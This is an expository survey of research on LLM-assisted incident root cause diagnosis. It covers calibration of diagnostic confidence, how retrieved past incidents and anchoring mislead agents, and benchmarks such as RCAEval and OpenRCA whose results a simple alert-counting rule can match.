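A monitor on the gauge, an input that helps distinguish the causes, would detect the change quickly even if the classifier ignored the gauge. It could also estimate the new mix of causes before anyone has confirmed them. If *a* is the share of pool incidents and each cause still produces its old readings, the gauge should read full in a share 0.05 + 0.85*a* of incidents. The observed 13.5% gives *a* = 0.10, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points for 200 incidents. The same calculation with timeouts has a standard error of about 41 points, too large to be useful. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025)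 connects this kind of estimation to calibration by converting methods that estimate class shares into calibration methods.

Confirmed causes give the most direct warning. At the old rate, ten incidents would include one certificate fault on average, and five or more would occur in only about one in 600 batches of ten. The new mix produces nine on average, so ten confirmed causes would normally be enough to reveal the change. This warning comes late because engineers must first find each cause independently of the model's answer.

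A successful repair does not confirm the initial diagnosis. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents diagnose and repair failures in live systems, agents repaired the failure in 22–62% of cases where their initial diagnosis was wrong. Some agents didn't understand the cause but matched a familiar symptom to an action that happened to work. Others noticed that the failure persisted and revised their hypothesis. A monitor that marked the initial diagnosis as correct whenever service recovered would therefore record many wrong diagnoses as correct.

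### New causes under old names

Softmax outputs sum to 1 over the listed causes, which leaves no probability for an unlisted one. Suppose a broken network link, which never occurred in the old record, starts to produce timeouts. The timeouts-only model receives its usual input, so it again predicts the pool with a confidence of 0.905. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) says such classifiers cannot detect unknown faults because of the *closed-set assumption* that all classes are known in advance. This assumption leads to misdiagnoses when new causes keep appearing, as they did in about a quarter of the incidents in RCACopilot's data.

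Evidence from medicine suggests that the highest softmax output can be a weak signal of a new cause, even though it might fall when symptoms match none of the known causes well. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tested whether this output could separate seizure types the model had never seen from those in its training data. The highest output had an AUROC of 0.551, little better than guessing. The energy score, which uses the raw scores before softmax normalizes them, reached 0.642. The classifier was only 55–74% accurate on the known types, which according to the paper limits any detector built on its outputs. A stronger classifier might therefore give a clearer signal.

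Research on industrial faults measures how often systems mistake new faults for known ones, separately from ordinary misclassification. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) reports the share of unknown faults that a system assigns to a known state and the share of known states that it wrongly calls unknown. Mistaking a new fault for a known one can lead operators to a wrong decision, while wrongly calling a known state unknown gives them extra work.

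### When models agree

Agreement between models trained on the same history is weak evidence for a diagnosis, because their errors are not independent. If three models each made independent errors in 10% of cases, all three would be wrong in only one case in a thousand. But ten different classifiers trained on the timeouts in the old record would all learn the same 0.905 probability that the pool is the cause, and would attribute every new incident with timeouts to it. They would always agree, but their diagnosis would be right in only 10.5% of cases. Roy and Minu's four kinds of intrusion detector likewise missed the same beaconing attacks. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the models used different data, for example if one used only the timeouts and another only the gauge.

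The Wi-Fi studies tried to replace stated confidence with other signals of reliability. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* combined agreement between models, stability across repeated runs, and the validity of the evidence in each diagnosis into one score. That score ranged from 0.075 to 0.625, varying far more than the stated confidences, but it did not predict which diagnoses were correct. In *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, accuracy did rise with a score based on stability and evidence validity. But the weights in this second score were chosen by hand, and the two scores differed in more than the agreement term, so the comparison does not show that agreement caused the first score to fail.

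### Confidence estimates built for incident diagnosis

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an early confidence estimator for cloud incident diagnoses. It needs only the incident description and the text of the proposed cause, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not disclose the internal probabilities that temperature scaling requires. Engineers might want such a tool because a wrong diagnosis can sound plausible. In one of the paper's examples, machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade, and GPT-4 blamed outdated firmware that was incompatible with the new version. The actual cause was a bug in how the system assigned processors to groups during startup.

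The method first retrieves similar past incidents, about 15 on average, with their causes. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents provide enough evidence to reason about the new one, then answers yes or no repeatedly. The share of yes answers is the evidence score. GPT-4 is then given the proposed cause as well and rates it for truthfulness, support from past incidents, and usefulness to an engineer. The method finally converts both scores into a confidence level, using thresholds that minimize expected calibration error (ECE) on 2,000 validation incidents.

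On 3,000 test incidents with causes proposed by GPT-4, the rating alone had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.261 on evenly spaced confidence levels. Fitting the thresholds reduced the ECE to 0.157, and adding the evidence score to complete the method reduced it to 0.082. Across five versions of the diagnosis system, the full method's ECE was 0.053–0.084, compared with 0.261–0.459 for the unadjusted rating. When the evidence score was low, GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate correct ones. The published version, *LM-PACE* (2024), reports that the method's ECE was 31% of the direct-prompting baseline's.

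A low ECE does not by itself show that the method separates good answers from bad. GPT-4's proposed causes were correct in 43.4% of cases, so a constant confidence of 0.434 would have had an ECE of zero. The figures also rely on a separate GPT-4 process to judge correctness by comparing each proposed cause with the recorded one. A human check provides better evidence for the method. People rated 86% of the proposed causes with a confidence of 80–100% as clearly or very similar to the true cause.

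Even so, the evidence score would probably not catch the error in the pool and certificate example. If retrieval returned 15 old incidents with timeouts, 13 or 14 of them would be pool faults. GPT-4 could reasonably rate this evidence as plentiful and as supporting a pool fault. The method is better suited to incidents with no good match in the history. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on incidents that look alike but have different causes.

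*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) identifies components inside language models that are associated with confident errors and intervenes on them to correct the models' confidence. This improved expected calibration error, log loss and the Brier score while maintaining accuracy, but the tests used five multiple-choice benchmarks, which are much simpler than open-ended diagnosis.

ARGUS dropped the model's stated confidence, which in a prototype was poorly calibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. Senja and colleagues replaced it with a label based on the share of data queries that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as past incidents and written procedures, that contributed to the prompt. The label therefore describes how well the evidence gathering went. Applying the published rules to the ten test scenarios gives seven diagnoses labeled "Very High" and three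 labeled "High". Reviewers rated all three "High" diagnoses fully correct, and the only two they rated partially correct were labeled "Very High". Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a diagnosis can be incomplete even when the queries are complete.

The label also cannot account for a source that the agent cannot query. In a real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that a job could not download its software image, but the root cause was a cleanup policy on Amazon's cloud that had deleted the image. ARGUS had no access to that part of the system, and its report did not indicate that anything was missing. Of six engineers interviewed about the assistant, two found the label useful and three either ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One warned that showing high confidence too early could send the team in the wrong direction.

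## How retrieved past incidents mislead language models

A retrieval system can match incidents only by their descriptions. If two incidents have similar descriptions but different causes, the language model starts its diagnosis from a detailed account of the wrong failure, often including a repair that worked for the earlier incident.

### From symptoms to the wrong precedent

In the earlier example, the service's record holds 180 incidents with a full connection pool and 20 with an expired certificate. Now another certificate has expired and requests are timing out. An agent writes a search query from what it can observe, perhaps "requests time out, error rate rising". The query does not mention certificates because the agent has not checked one yet.

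If the 189 old incidents with timeouts all have similar wording, the search ranks them almost at random, and the top result has a 0.905 probability of being a pool fault. If the search returns five results, there is still a 60% chance that all five are pool faults. RCACopilot avoids this by taking each of its five incidents from a different cause category, but that requires past incidents to be reliably categorized.

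A nearest-neighbour search also returns results when no past incident is relevant, because some stored vector is always the nearest. Designers can set a minimum similarity, as in the Kubernetes assistant ARGUS, or let the model answer "Unseen incident", as in RCACopilot. But a minimum similarity would not help here, because the old pool incidents are similar to the new one.

An agent with tools can still correct a wrong diagnosis by querying the running system, but the past incident influences what it looks for. After reading about a full connection pool, it will probably check the database connections. It may treat a few busy connections as confirmation, although some are busy in any incident. The certificate's expiry date would settle the question, but the past incident gives the agent no reason to check it.

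### Four kinds of memory on the same incidents

Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, measured how different kinds of memory affect an agent's diagnoses. They ran four versions of an agent on the same stream of 200 incidents. All four used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could inspect the running cluster and the source code.

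The incidents came from a variant of the SREGym benchmark. The team turned SREGym's 90 faults into templates that keep the type of fault but vary the affected service and details such as port numbers. A generator then built each incident from one or more of these faults, across four applications.

One version of the agent had no memory. Two others stored the full history of every earlier investigation with a short summary of each. One of these used an embedding search to retrieve the five histories with the most similar summaries, while in the other the agent read the summaries and chose the relevant histories itself. The last version was the researchers' own system, the Self-Defining Operator (SDO), which stores repair guides called playbooks instead of histories.

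| Memory | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Histories, embedding search | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Histories, chosen by the model | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| Playbooks (SDO) | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

Both versions with raw histories scored lower than the agent without memory. The embedding search could rank incidents with similar symptoms above those with the same root cause, and near-duplicates took up more of the results as the store grew. The agent often discarded retrieved summaries that did not fit the cluster and started from scratch, which limited the damage, but at other times the irrelevant incidents misled it.

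Letting the model choose did much more harm. The store grew by one history per incident, so the agent spent more and more tokens on reading. It handed much of this work to nested agents, which often repeated one another's checks, and then reread the histories they had flagged. Once an early history looked relevant, the agent tended to pursue the hypothesis from that history even when later evidence supported a different one. Li and colleagues call this an anchoring effect. They identified it by reading the agents' records and do not report how often it occurred.

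### Playbooks and detectors

After SDO resolves an incident, the agent writes a *playbook* that explains how to recognise one root cause in the live system and how to repair it. The playbook uses placeholders instead of service names, so it also applies when the same fault affects a different service.

The agent also writes a *detector*, a short program that checks the cluster for a specific condition. For example, one detector checks every deployed service for references to configuration objects that don't exist. If it finds one, it reports the service, the missing object and the playbook to consult. Detectors run without a language model and return nothing when their condition is absent.

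Several root causes can produce the condition a detector checks for, so SDO instructs the agent to treat each result as a lead and verify it in the live cluster. If no playbook fits, the agent proposes a cause, works out what effects it should have in the cluster, and looks for them.

SDO's memory can still store wrong causes. Before saving a detector, SDO checks that the detector's code compiles and that the playbooks it names exist, but neither check verifies the recorded cause. In the original SREGym tests, agents repaired many failures that they had initially misdiagnosed. A similar repair in SDO could leave a playbook that gives the wrong cause. Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

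### What each search returned

To compare only the search methods, Li and colleagues built a memory from 50 incidents, froze it, and searched the same playbooks in three ways. They used 30 new incidents whose faults were in the memory and 30 whose faults were not. Precision is the share of returned playbooks that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant playbooks that the search returned.

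| Search method | Precision | Recall | Novel incidents with a false match | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.08 | 0.40 | 30 of 30 | 64.4 s |
| Model reads the playbooks | 0.53 | 0.77 | 5 of 30 | 483.4 s |
| Detectors | 0.48 | 0.73 | 9 of 30 | 10.8 s |

Embedding search returned five playbooks for every incident, so it produced a false match for every novel incident. The fixed number of results also explains much of its low precision. Judging from the figures, the 30 recurring incidents had about 30 relevant playbooks in total, and embedding search found 12 of them in its 150 results. Even a perfect search that always returned five playbooks would have had a precision of only 0.20.

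Embedding search missed about 18 of the 30 relevant playbooks, while the detectors missed about 8. The fixed number of results does not explain this low recall. Li and colleagues attribute it to a difference in wording, since incidents describe concrete symptoms and playbooks use general terms. A search over ordinary incident histories would suffer less from this mismatch, so the precision of 0.08 is not a good estimate for such a search.

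The model was the most accurate at selecting playbooks, but its diagnoses were the worst when it selected from raw histories. This suggests that the poor diagnoses came more from the form of the stored material than from the model's ability to choose. However, the playbook test ended with the search, so it does not show what diagnoses would have followed.

About half of the playbooks the detectors returned were irrelevant. According to Li and colleagues, the main reason is that the same symptom often fits several playbooks with different root causes. The agent then has to find evidence that distinguishes them.

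### Faster repairs, similar accuracy

The team also had SDO diagnose and repair both sets of 30 incidents, and compared it with the agent without memory. On recurring faults, SDO's median time to resolution was 282 seconds, versus 584 without memory, and median token use fell from 5.4 million to 2.2 million. But accuracy did not improve. SDO diagnosed 20 of the 30 incidents correctly, and the agent without memory diagnosed 21. Incidents could contain several faults, and both agents sometimes found only some of them.

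The detectors returned irrelevant playbooks in 9 of the 30 incidents with novel faults. Li and colleagues report that the agent inspected and discarded them without being misled. It diagnosed 18 incidents correctly, compared with 19 for the agent without memory, and its median token use was 17.7% higher. Nine cases are too few to show that the agent reliably rejects false matches. Even if such matches misled it 28% of the time, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in nine cases.

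The results from the main stream are also uncertain. If each rate is a share of 200 independent incidents, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The drop of 28.9 points when the model chose from histories is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop of 7 points with embedding search is only about 1.5 standard errors, and SDO's gain of 3 points is about 0.7.

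Comparing the four versions incident by incident could give a more precise estimate, since they all processed the same stream. Li and colleagues report no such comparison, no repeat runs and no confidence intervals. They also do not explain why their percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of incidents out of 200.

Because the team injected the faults, it knew their true causes. But it drew the faults from a fixed set of templates, so they probably recurred more regularly than they would in a real service. That regularity should have helped every version with a memory, which makes the poor results with raw histories more striking. Sonnet 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model when the study appeared in October 2026. A newer model might be better at rejecting misleading past incidents, but it might also gain less from good ones.

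### Anchoring without past incidents

Agents can also settle on a wrong hypothesis without seeing any past incidents. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) tested six open-source models on faults in two microservice applications. The models received alerts and information about how services and machines depend on one another, but no past incidents.

The researchers compiled a list of 16 reasoning errors and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 records of the models' reasoning. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled records and reported close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). The average record contained about five of the 16 errors.

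One of these errors is *anchoring*, which they define as fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives. Anchoring and related errors, such as self-contradiction, were more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models. Correct diagnoses were at least 15 percentage points less common in records with anchoring than in records without it, a relative drop of at least 45%. Failing to revise a claim after contrary evidence had a similarly strong association with wrong answers.

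These figures do not show how many wrong diagnoses anchoring caused, because a difficult incident could lead to both anchoring and a wrong answer. The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. On the easier dataset, the best model had the correct location and type of fault among its three guesses in only 36% of cases.

Extra information sometimes made the models less accurate. When Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts derived from traces, the share of fully correct hypotheses rose by up to 7 percentage points. The models had focused on which service called which and overlooked other relationships, such as which machine a service ran on. A long incident history might distract a model in the same way, but Riddell and colleagues did not test this.

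### A lost cache that looks like heavy traffic

Engineers see similar errors in live incidents. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 conference talk, Alex Palcuie described using Claude to diagnose failures in Anthropic's own service. He considers it superhuman at gathering evidence from logs and metrics, but does not trust it to tell causation from correlation.

In his example, a service loses the cache that saves the results of processing earlier parts of a conversation, so its servers have to process many prompts again. The graph then shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Claude reads this as a rise in demand and recommends more servers, when the actual problem is the lost cache.

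Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. Adding an explanation to its standing instructions solves the problem for this type of incident, but he expects the same confusion in the "other 99 situations". Like a playbook, the correction helps when the same cause returns but does not teach the model to question correlations in general. Palcuie also warns that a new engineer would easily accept Claude's explanation.

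Palcuie gives a counterexample from New Year's Eve, in which Claude kept gathering evidence after it had found a plausible explanation. Errors had risen on one of Anthropic's models, and Claude traced them to a crash in the image-processing code. It then examined the failed requests and found that they came from about 200 accounts, all sending exactly 22 images. With further queries, it found about 4,000 accounts created in the same period with the same email pattern, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary software bug.

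His team also uses Claude to draft reports on past incidents, and he finds that it settles on a single root cause too quickly. If nobody reviews these drafts, their mistakes can enter the record that later searches draw on. The team now has Claude mark uncertain passages, and treats a report as official only after a person has resolved them. These are one engineer's observations, not measurements, but he has seen the tool work on real incidents, which the benchmarks do not include.

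### Studies in which precedents helped

Past cases greatly improved diagnosis in a study of software bugs. Guan, Xu and Rogers (2026) used 1,172 resolved bug reports from Dataverse, a platform for storing research data, in *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis*. A language model condensed past reports and their discussions into records of the symptom, root cause and resolution. For each test report, the system retrieved the three most similar records, excluding the report's own, and GPT-5.2 wrote a diagnosis.

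A second language model scored each diagnosis as 0, 0.5 or 1 against the cause the developers had established. The average score was 0.238 without past cases and 0.931 with the structured records. The researchers manually checked the scores for 123 reports and considered every score reasonable.

Using fragments of raw text from past reports raised the score only to 0.325. Yet these answers scored 0.865 for groundedness, a measure of whether the retrieved text supports an answer's claims, so an answer can follow its sources closely and still give the wrong cause. Guan and colleagues explain that splitting a discussion into fragments can separate a symptom from its cause. Their comparison may overstate the benefit of structure, because the structured records came from about 1,400 reports, while the index held only 1,147 fragments and probably covered less of the history.

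The Dataverse bugs also had unusually close matches, with a similarity of at least 0.90 between the new report and the retrieved record in 55% of cases. Many of these may have been near-duplicates, such as two reports of the same bug, but the study does not report how many. The index also included bugs that users reported after the one being tested, which would not be available to a system in actual use.

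Precedents made less difference in a study of accidents at sea. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used 13,329 reports from Korea's maritime safety tribunal. A model received a description of an accident and 40 passages, typically from 10 to 13 other cases. A language model judge rated its explanations 3.72 out of 5 on average with these precedents and 3.34 without them.

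Precedents hardly improved the model's choice of the main group of causes, which was correct in 77.1% of cases without them and 77.4% with them. In a test set of about 2,000 accidents, that is about six more correct answers, a difference chance could easily explain. Precedents may therefore have improved the detail and wording of explanations more than the basic diagnosis. The same may also be true in the GPT-4 study of cloud incidents, where similar cases brought answers closer to the engineers' own text.

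Precedents did correct some conclusions the model had drawn from incidental details. One accident was an explosion on a ship with an intoxicated crew. The model attributed the explosion to alcohol vapour when it had no precedents, but identified the ignition of propane gas when it had them.

### When precedents improve a diagnosis

The studies differ in what the model could find out for itself, as well as in the form of the past cases:

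| Study and past cases | Current evidence | Without past cases | With past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, raw histories, embedding search | Live cluster | 72.3% | 65.3% |
| Li and colleagues, raw histories, chosen by the model | Live cluster | 72.3% | 43.4% |
| Li and colleagues, playbooks | Live cluster | 72.3% | 75.3% |
| Guan and colleagues, text fragments | Bug report | 0.238 | 0.325 |
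| Guan and colleagues, structured records | Bug report | 0.238 | 0.931 |
| Kim and Kim, tribunal passages | Accident description | 77.1% | 77.4% |

The scores measure different things, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Precedents helped most where the model did worst without them. A simple calculation shows why this might be so. Let *b* be the model's accuracy without precedents, *a* its accuracy with a precedent that has the right cause, and *m* its accuracy with a precedent that has the wrong cause. If a share *q* of incidents receives a precedent with the right cause, precedents improve accuracy when

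q · a + (1 − q) · m > b, or equivalently q > (b − m) / (a − m), provided that a > m

Suppose an agent diagnoses 90% of incidents correctly when its retrieved precedent has the right cause and 50% when the precedent has the wrong one. If the agent is right 72% of the time without precedents, retrieval helps only if more than 55% of them have the right cause. For a model that is right 24% of the time without precedents, 90% with a right one and 10% with a wrong one, the threshold is about 18%. The accuracies with precedents are invented, but the two baselines are close to those in the studies by Li and Guan. Li's agents could investigate the cluster, whereas Guan's model had only the bug report and depended on past cases for facts about the software.

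The structure of the record mainly affects *a*. A record that links a symptom to its cause and repair is easier to apply than a long history or a fragment of one. The share of recurring causes limits *q*, because a search cannot return the right cause if the record does not contain it. Frequent recurrence is not enough, though, since Li and colleagues drew their faults repeatedly from the same templates and raw histories still did not help.

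Checking current evidence raises *m*. If an agent rejects every misleading precedent and then investigates as well as it would have without one, *m* equals *b*, and precedents cannot reduce its accuracy. SDO's results on novel faults are consistent with this, but the sample is small. On recurring faults, the agent could often find the cause without a playbook, so *a* was close to *b* and the playbooks mainly saved time.

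The models in the Dataverse and maritime studies could compare a past incident only with a written description of the new one, which may lack the evidence needed to tell whether the two share a cause. An agent with access to the live system can look for that evidence, but it depends on accurate telemetry. An attacker who can insert false log entries or measurements could lead the agent to the wrong cause even if it checks every past incident.

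## How much of a benchmark can be solved from symptoms alone

Researchers usually test whether a diagnosis system can find causes by running it on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of incidents with known causes. If the symptoms alone happen to be enough to identify the cause in most of those incidents, a system that relies on surface features will also score highly.

A *surface-only baseline* measures how much of a benchmark can be solved from symptoms alone. It is a simple rule that uses only symptoms, such as "blame the service with the most alerts", and cannot trace how a failure spread. If it scores as well as a sophisticated model, the model could have reached its score from symptoms too, so the benchmark does not show that the model finds causes. The model may still be able to find them, but testing this requires incidents on which the simple rule fails.

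### Counting alerts

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, built a surface-only baseline for microservices and presented the results at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. Their rule, SimpleRCA, blames the service with the most alerts. It raises an alert in three situations:

- A metric exceeds a threshold based on its own history, such as three standard deviations above the mean.
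- A service's 95th-percentile latency reaches a multiple of its normal value, such as three times.
- The number of log lines containing words like ERROR, FAIL or EXCEPTION passes a fixed limit.

SimpleRCA does not use information about which service calls which, or learn from past diagnoses. Fang and colleagues ran it on eleven public datasets and took the competing methods' scores from earlier papers. In the dataset names below, TT, OB, SS and SN stand for the demonstration applications Train Ticket, Online Boutique, Sock Shop and SocialNetwork. The last column gives the share of incidents in which only the faulty service had strong symptoms.

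| Dataset | Incidents | Published method | Its top-1 accuracy | SimpleRCA | Only faulty service has strong symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nezha-TT | 45 | Nezha | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Nezha-OB | 56 | Nezha | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Eadro-TT | 81 | Eadro | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Eadro-SN | 36 | Eadro | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| AIOps-2021 | 159 | ART | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| RE2-TT | 90 | BARO | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
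| RE2-OB | 90 | BARO | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| RE2-SS | 90 | BARO | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| RE3-TT | 30 | BARO | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RE3-OB | 30 | BARO | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| RE3-SS | 30 | BARO | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

SimpleRCA had the higher top-1 accuracy on seven of the eleven datasets. Six of these wins were against BARO, which uses only metrics, while SimpleRCA also uses logs and traces. Against the three methods that combine several kinds of telemetry, it won once and lost four times. The win was on Nezha-TT, by 42 correct diagnoses to 39.

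The gap of 0.83 to 0.00 on RE3-SS also makes BARO look worse than it was. BARO had the faulty service among its first three guesses in 83% of these incidents, compared with 90% for SimpleRCA. If BARO had ordered those three guesses randomly, the faulty service would have come first in roughly a quarter of the incidents. BARO must have consistently ranked something else above it, and the paper does not explain why.

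Eadro beat SimpleRCA by 18 and 14 percentage points. Fang and colleagues attribute Eadro's high accuracy largely to overlap between the patterns in its training and test sets. A trained model can recognise a near-copy of an incident it has already seen, which SimpleRCA cannot do. Comparing models with a surface-only baseline therefore doesn't reveal every shortcut, so researchers also need to test models on systems they were not trained on.

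### When the loudest service is the faulty one

Nearly half of these incidents came from a single benchmark, *RCAEval*. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built it by deliberately causing 735 failures in Train Ticket, Online Boutique and Sock Shop, which have between 12 and 64 services each. Of the eleven types of fault they used, four exhaust a resource (processor time, memory, disk or network sockets), two delay or drop network packets, and five are bugs in the code. Fang and colleagues left out RE1, the part of the benchmark with 375 of the failures, because it contains only metrics. RE2 and RE3 also include logs and traces.

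Each failure has two labels, the faulty service and an indicator that points to the fault. For a processor fault, the indicator is the processor usage of the affected container, so the correct answer is the metric that the fault directly raises. Pham and colleagues repeated each combination of fault and service five times in RE1 and three times in RE2. If a team split these failures at random into training and test sets, many test cases would have a near-copy in the training set.

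*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) uses RCAEval to test nine causal discovery methods and 21 root cause analysis methods. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the same number of methods. Many of those struggled to do better than picking a service at random, so elaborate methods can fail even when the symptoms are obvious.

To explain SimpleRCA's success, Fang and colleagues examined where symptoms appeared in all 737 incidents. They counted a service's symptoms as strong if its error count or a metric relevant to the fault exceeded a preset threshold, such as twice its earlier average. In 68% of incidents, only the faulty service had strong symptoms. In 18%, no service did, and in the remaining 14%, another service had stronger symptoms than the faulty one.

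When only the faulty service has strong symptoms, a system that counts alerts and one that traces the failure to its origin would both correctly blame that service. When no service has strong symptoms, there may not be enough evidence for any method. That leaves about 105 incidents that could clearly separate the two kinds of system. About 21 of them are in RE3-OB, and Fang and colleagues consider that dataset's quality questionable, because its faults appear mostly in the logs and their classification counted only error lines. The two Nezha datasets contain no such incidents.

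On six of the eleven datasets, SimpleRCA's accuracy matches, to two decimal places, the share of incidents with strong symptoms only in the faulty service. This supports the paper's explanation, but both figures depend on similar thresholds, so the match is not independent confirmation. On RE2-SS, however, SimpleRCA was right in only 24% of incidents, although 60% had strong symptoms only in the faulty service. The classification of incidents considered only signals relevant to the known fault, while SimpleRCA counts every alert, so unrelated alerts may have outnumbered the relevant ones.

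Failures also had little chance to spread in the test systems. Nezha-TT received about one request every eight seconds, and on most datasets a request passed through at most two to four levels of service calls. RE2-TT has 69 services, but its requests reached only 27 of them. In three processor faults from Eadro's data, processor usage rose sharply in the faulty service and stayed flat everywhere else.

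### A harder benchmark

Fang and colleagues then built their own benchmark on a version of Train Ticket with 50 services. A load generator varied the steps simulated customers took to book a ticket. It sent an average of 16.5 requests per second, which reached 42 of the services through up to seven levels of calls. The team injected 9,152 faults and discarded the 84.4% that had no noticeable effect on users. Many faults that stressed the processor or memory were either too weak to matter or so strong that the system shut down the process causing the stress. The final benchmark has 1,430 incidents covering 25 types of fault.

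Eleven published methods averaged a top-1 accuracy of 0.21, and the best of them, MicroRCA, reached 0.37. On their project page, Fang and colleagues contrast this average with scores above 90% on simpler datasets. But in their own comparison, the published methods exceeded 90% on only three of the eleven datasets.

The drop does not measure how much these methods relied on surface features, because several other things changed at the same time:

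- The new benchmark includes faults in name resolution and system clocks, on which nearly every method scored at or close to zero.
- Some faults are in parts of the system without monitoring, such as databases. Methods may fail on these because the evidence is absent, not because they ignore it.
- Nezha assumes that faults make events more frequent, but when a fault kills a container, its events stop. This wrong assumption helps explain why Nezha's accuracy was only 0.04.
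- The old scores came from the methods' original papers, while the new ones came from versions that Fang and colleagues had adapted to a common framework.

SimpleRCA's accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.93 on the four older Train Ticket datasets and 0.28 on the new benchmark, which uses the same application. So the service with the most alerts is the wrong answer much more often in the new benchmark. A more direct check would be how often another service had stronger symptoms than the faulty one, but Fang and colleagues do not report this for the new benchmark.

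SimpleRCA still had a higher top-1 accuracy than seven of the eleven methods, though three of those seven needed training and so were tested on only a fifth of the data, which makes them harder to compare. The other four methods beat SimpleRCA by only 6 to 9 percentage points. In 80% of incidents, the faulty service was among the five with the most alerts, a better top-5 result than any published method achieved. A top-1 accuracy of around 0.3 on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a method can find causes.

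The rule's results also depend on the type of fault. When the fault made a service abort requests, SimpleRCA ranked the faulty service first in 13% of incidents and among the first five in 93%. Alerts narrowed the search to a few services but did not show where the failure had started, probably because services that depended on the faulty one also raised alerts.

### Anomalies when nothing is wrong

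Counting alerts or comparing their size can mislead a model because some signals always look abnormal. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in Bank, a dataset in the public benchmark OpenRCA. Bank contains ten days of telemetry and 136 injected-fault incidents from a banking system.

Telemetry is too large to fit into a language model's prompt, so existing systems first select the signals that look anomalous. They often score a metric by how many standard deviations it lies from its average over the few minutes around the incident. Lee and colleagues applied the same kind of selection to ten-minute windows in which there was no fault:

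- A memory metric on one application server looked anomalous in 97% of these windows. Memory use rose and fell in a five-minute cycle, and the short comparison period did not capture its full range. Using the whole fault-free period for comparison reduced the rate to 4%.
- Routine log messages about freeing memory contain the words "Allocation Failure". A keyword search flagged them on four servers in 82–87% of the windows.
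- Requests to two other components were flagged as slow in 97–98% of the windows.

Even if the memory metric looked anomalous in every incident, the anomaly would be only 1/0.97 = 1.03 times as common during incidents as at other times, so it would provide almost no evidence of a fault. Other signals were much more informative. For example, a cache memory metric on the same server crossed the threshold in only 17 windows in ten days, and 13 of those were during incidents. The prompt presented both metrics in the same format, without showing how common each anomaly was.

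On Bank, the faulty component was among the candidates in 99% of incidents but had the largest anomaly score in only 8%, so a rule that picks the largest score would almost always fail. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, nevertheless gave a large anomaly score as the reason for its choice in 76% of 640 responses, and in 68% its answer contradicted its own analysis of how the failure had spread. Claude Opus 5 classified the responses, and the researchers reviewed the classifications.

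Larger models also did poorly with prompts of this kind. In Bank and two other OpenRCA datasets, the question about an incident could ask for the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it occurred. Across these datasets, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every part correctly in about 10.5% of incidents, compared with less than 4% for three small models.

#### Splitting the score

Lee and colleagues also examined FoundRoot-14B, a model trained specifically for root cause analysis. In 72% of incidents, its first answer was the component with the most anomalous metrics. The model was right in 83% of the incidents where that component was the root cause and in none of the others.

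This split is more informative than overall accuracy. If the component with the most anomalies is the root cause in a share *s* of incidents, a model with these two rates has an overall accuracy of 0.83*s*. The same model would score 56% on a benchmark where *s* is 68% and 7% on one where *s* is 8%. Reporting accuracy separately for incidents that a surface-only rule gets wrong would make this dependence on *s* visible without new data.

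A similar comparison can show what a model takes from an example in its prompt. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a correct, step-by-step diagnosis of another incident. When both incidents had the same faulty component, the share of correct first answers rose from 16% to 56%. When the researchers hid the component names in the example, the share rose only to 21%, so most of the gain came from the name rather than the reasoning. When the example had a different faulty component, the share fell to 9%, and 44% of answers repeated the component from the example.

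#### Adding the normal rate

To give the model the missing context, Lee and colleagues calculated how often each metric and log signal looks anomalous without a fault:

normal rate = fault-free windows in which the signal is flagged / all fault-free windows

The new prompt states this rate next to each signal's anomaly score and lists the components with the rarest anomalies first. With this prompt and no further training, Qwen3-4B's average share of fully correct answers on the three OpenRCA datasets rose from about 4% to 20%.

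The rates may not account for the whole gain. The new prompt also bases its anomaly scores on the full fault-free period, lists the components in a different order, and states when each signal first became anomalous. The timing information probably explains why the model improved most at identifying when the fault occurred.

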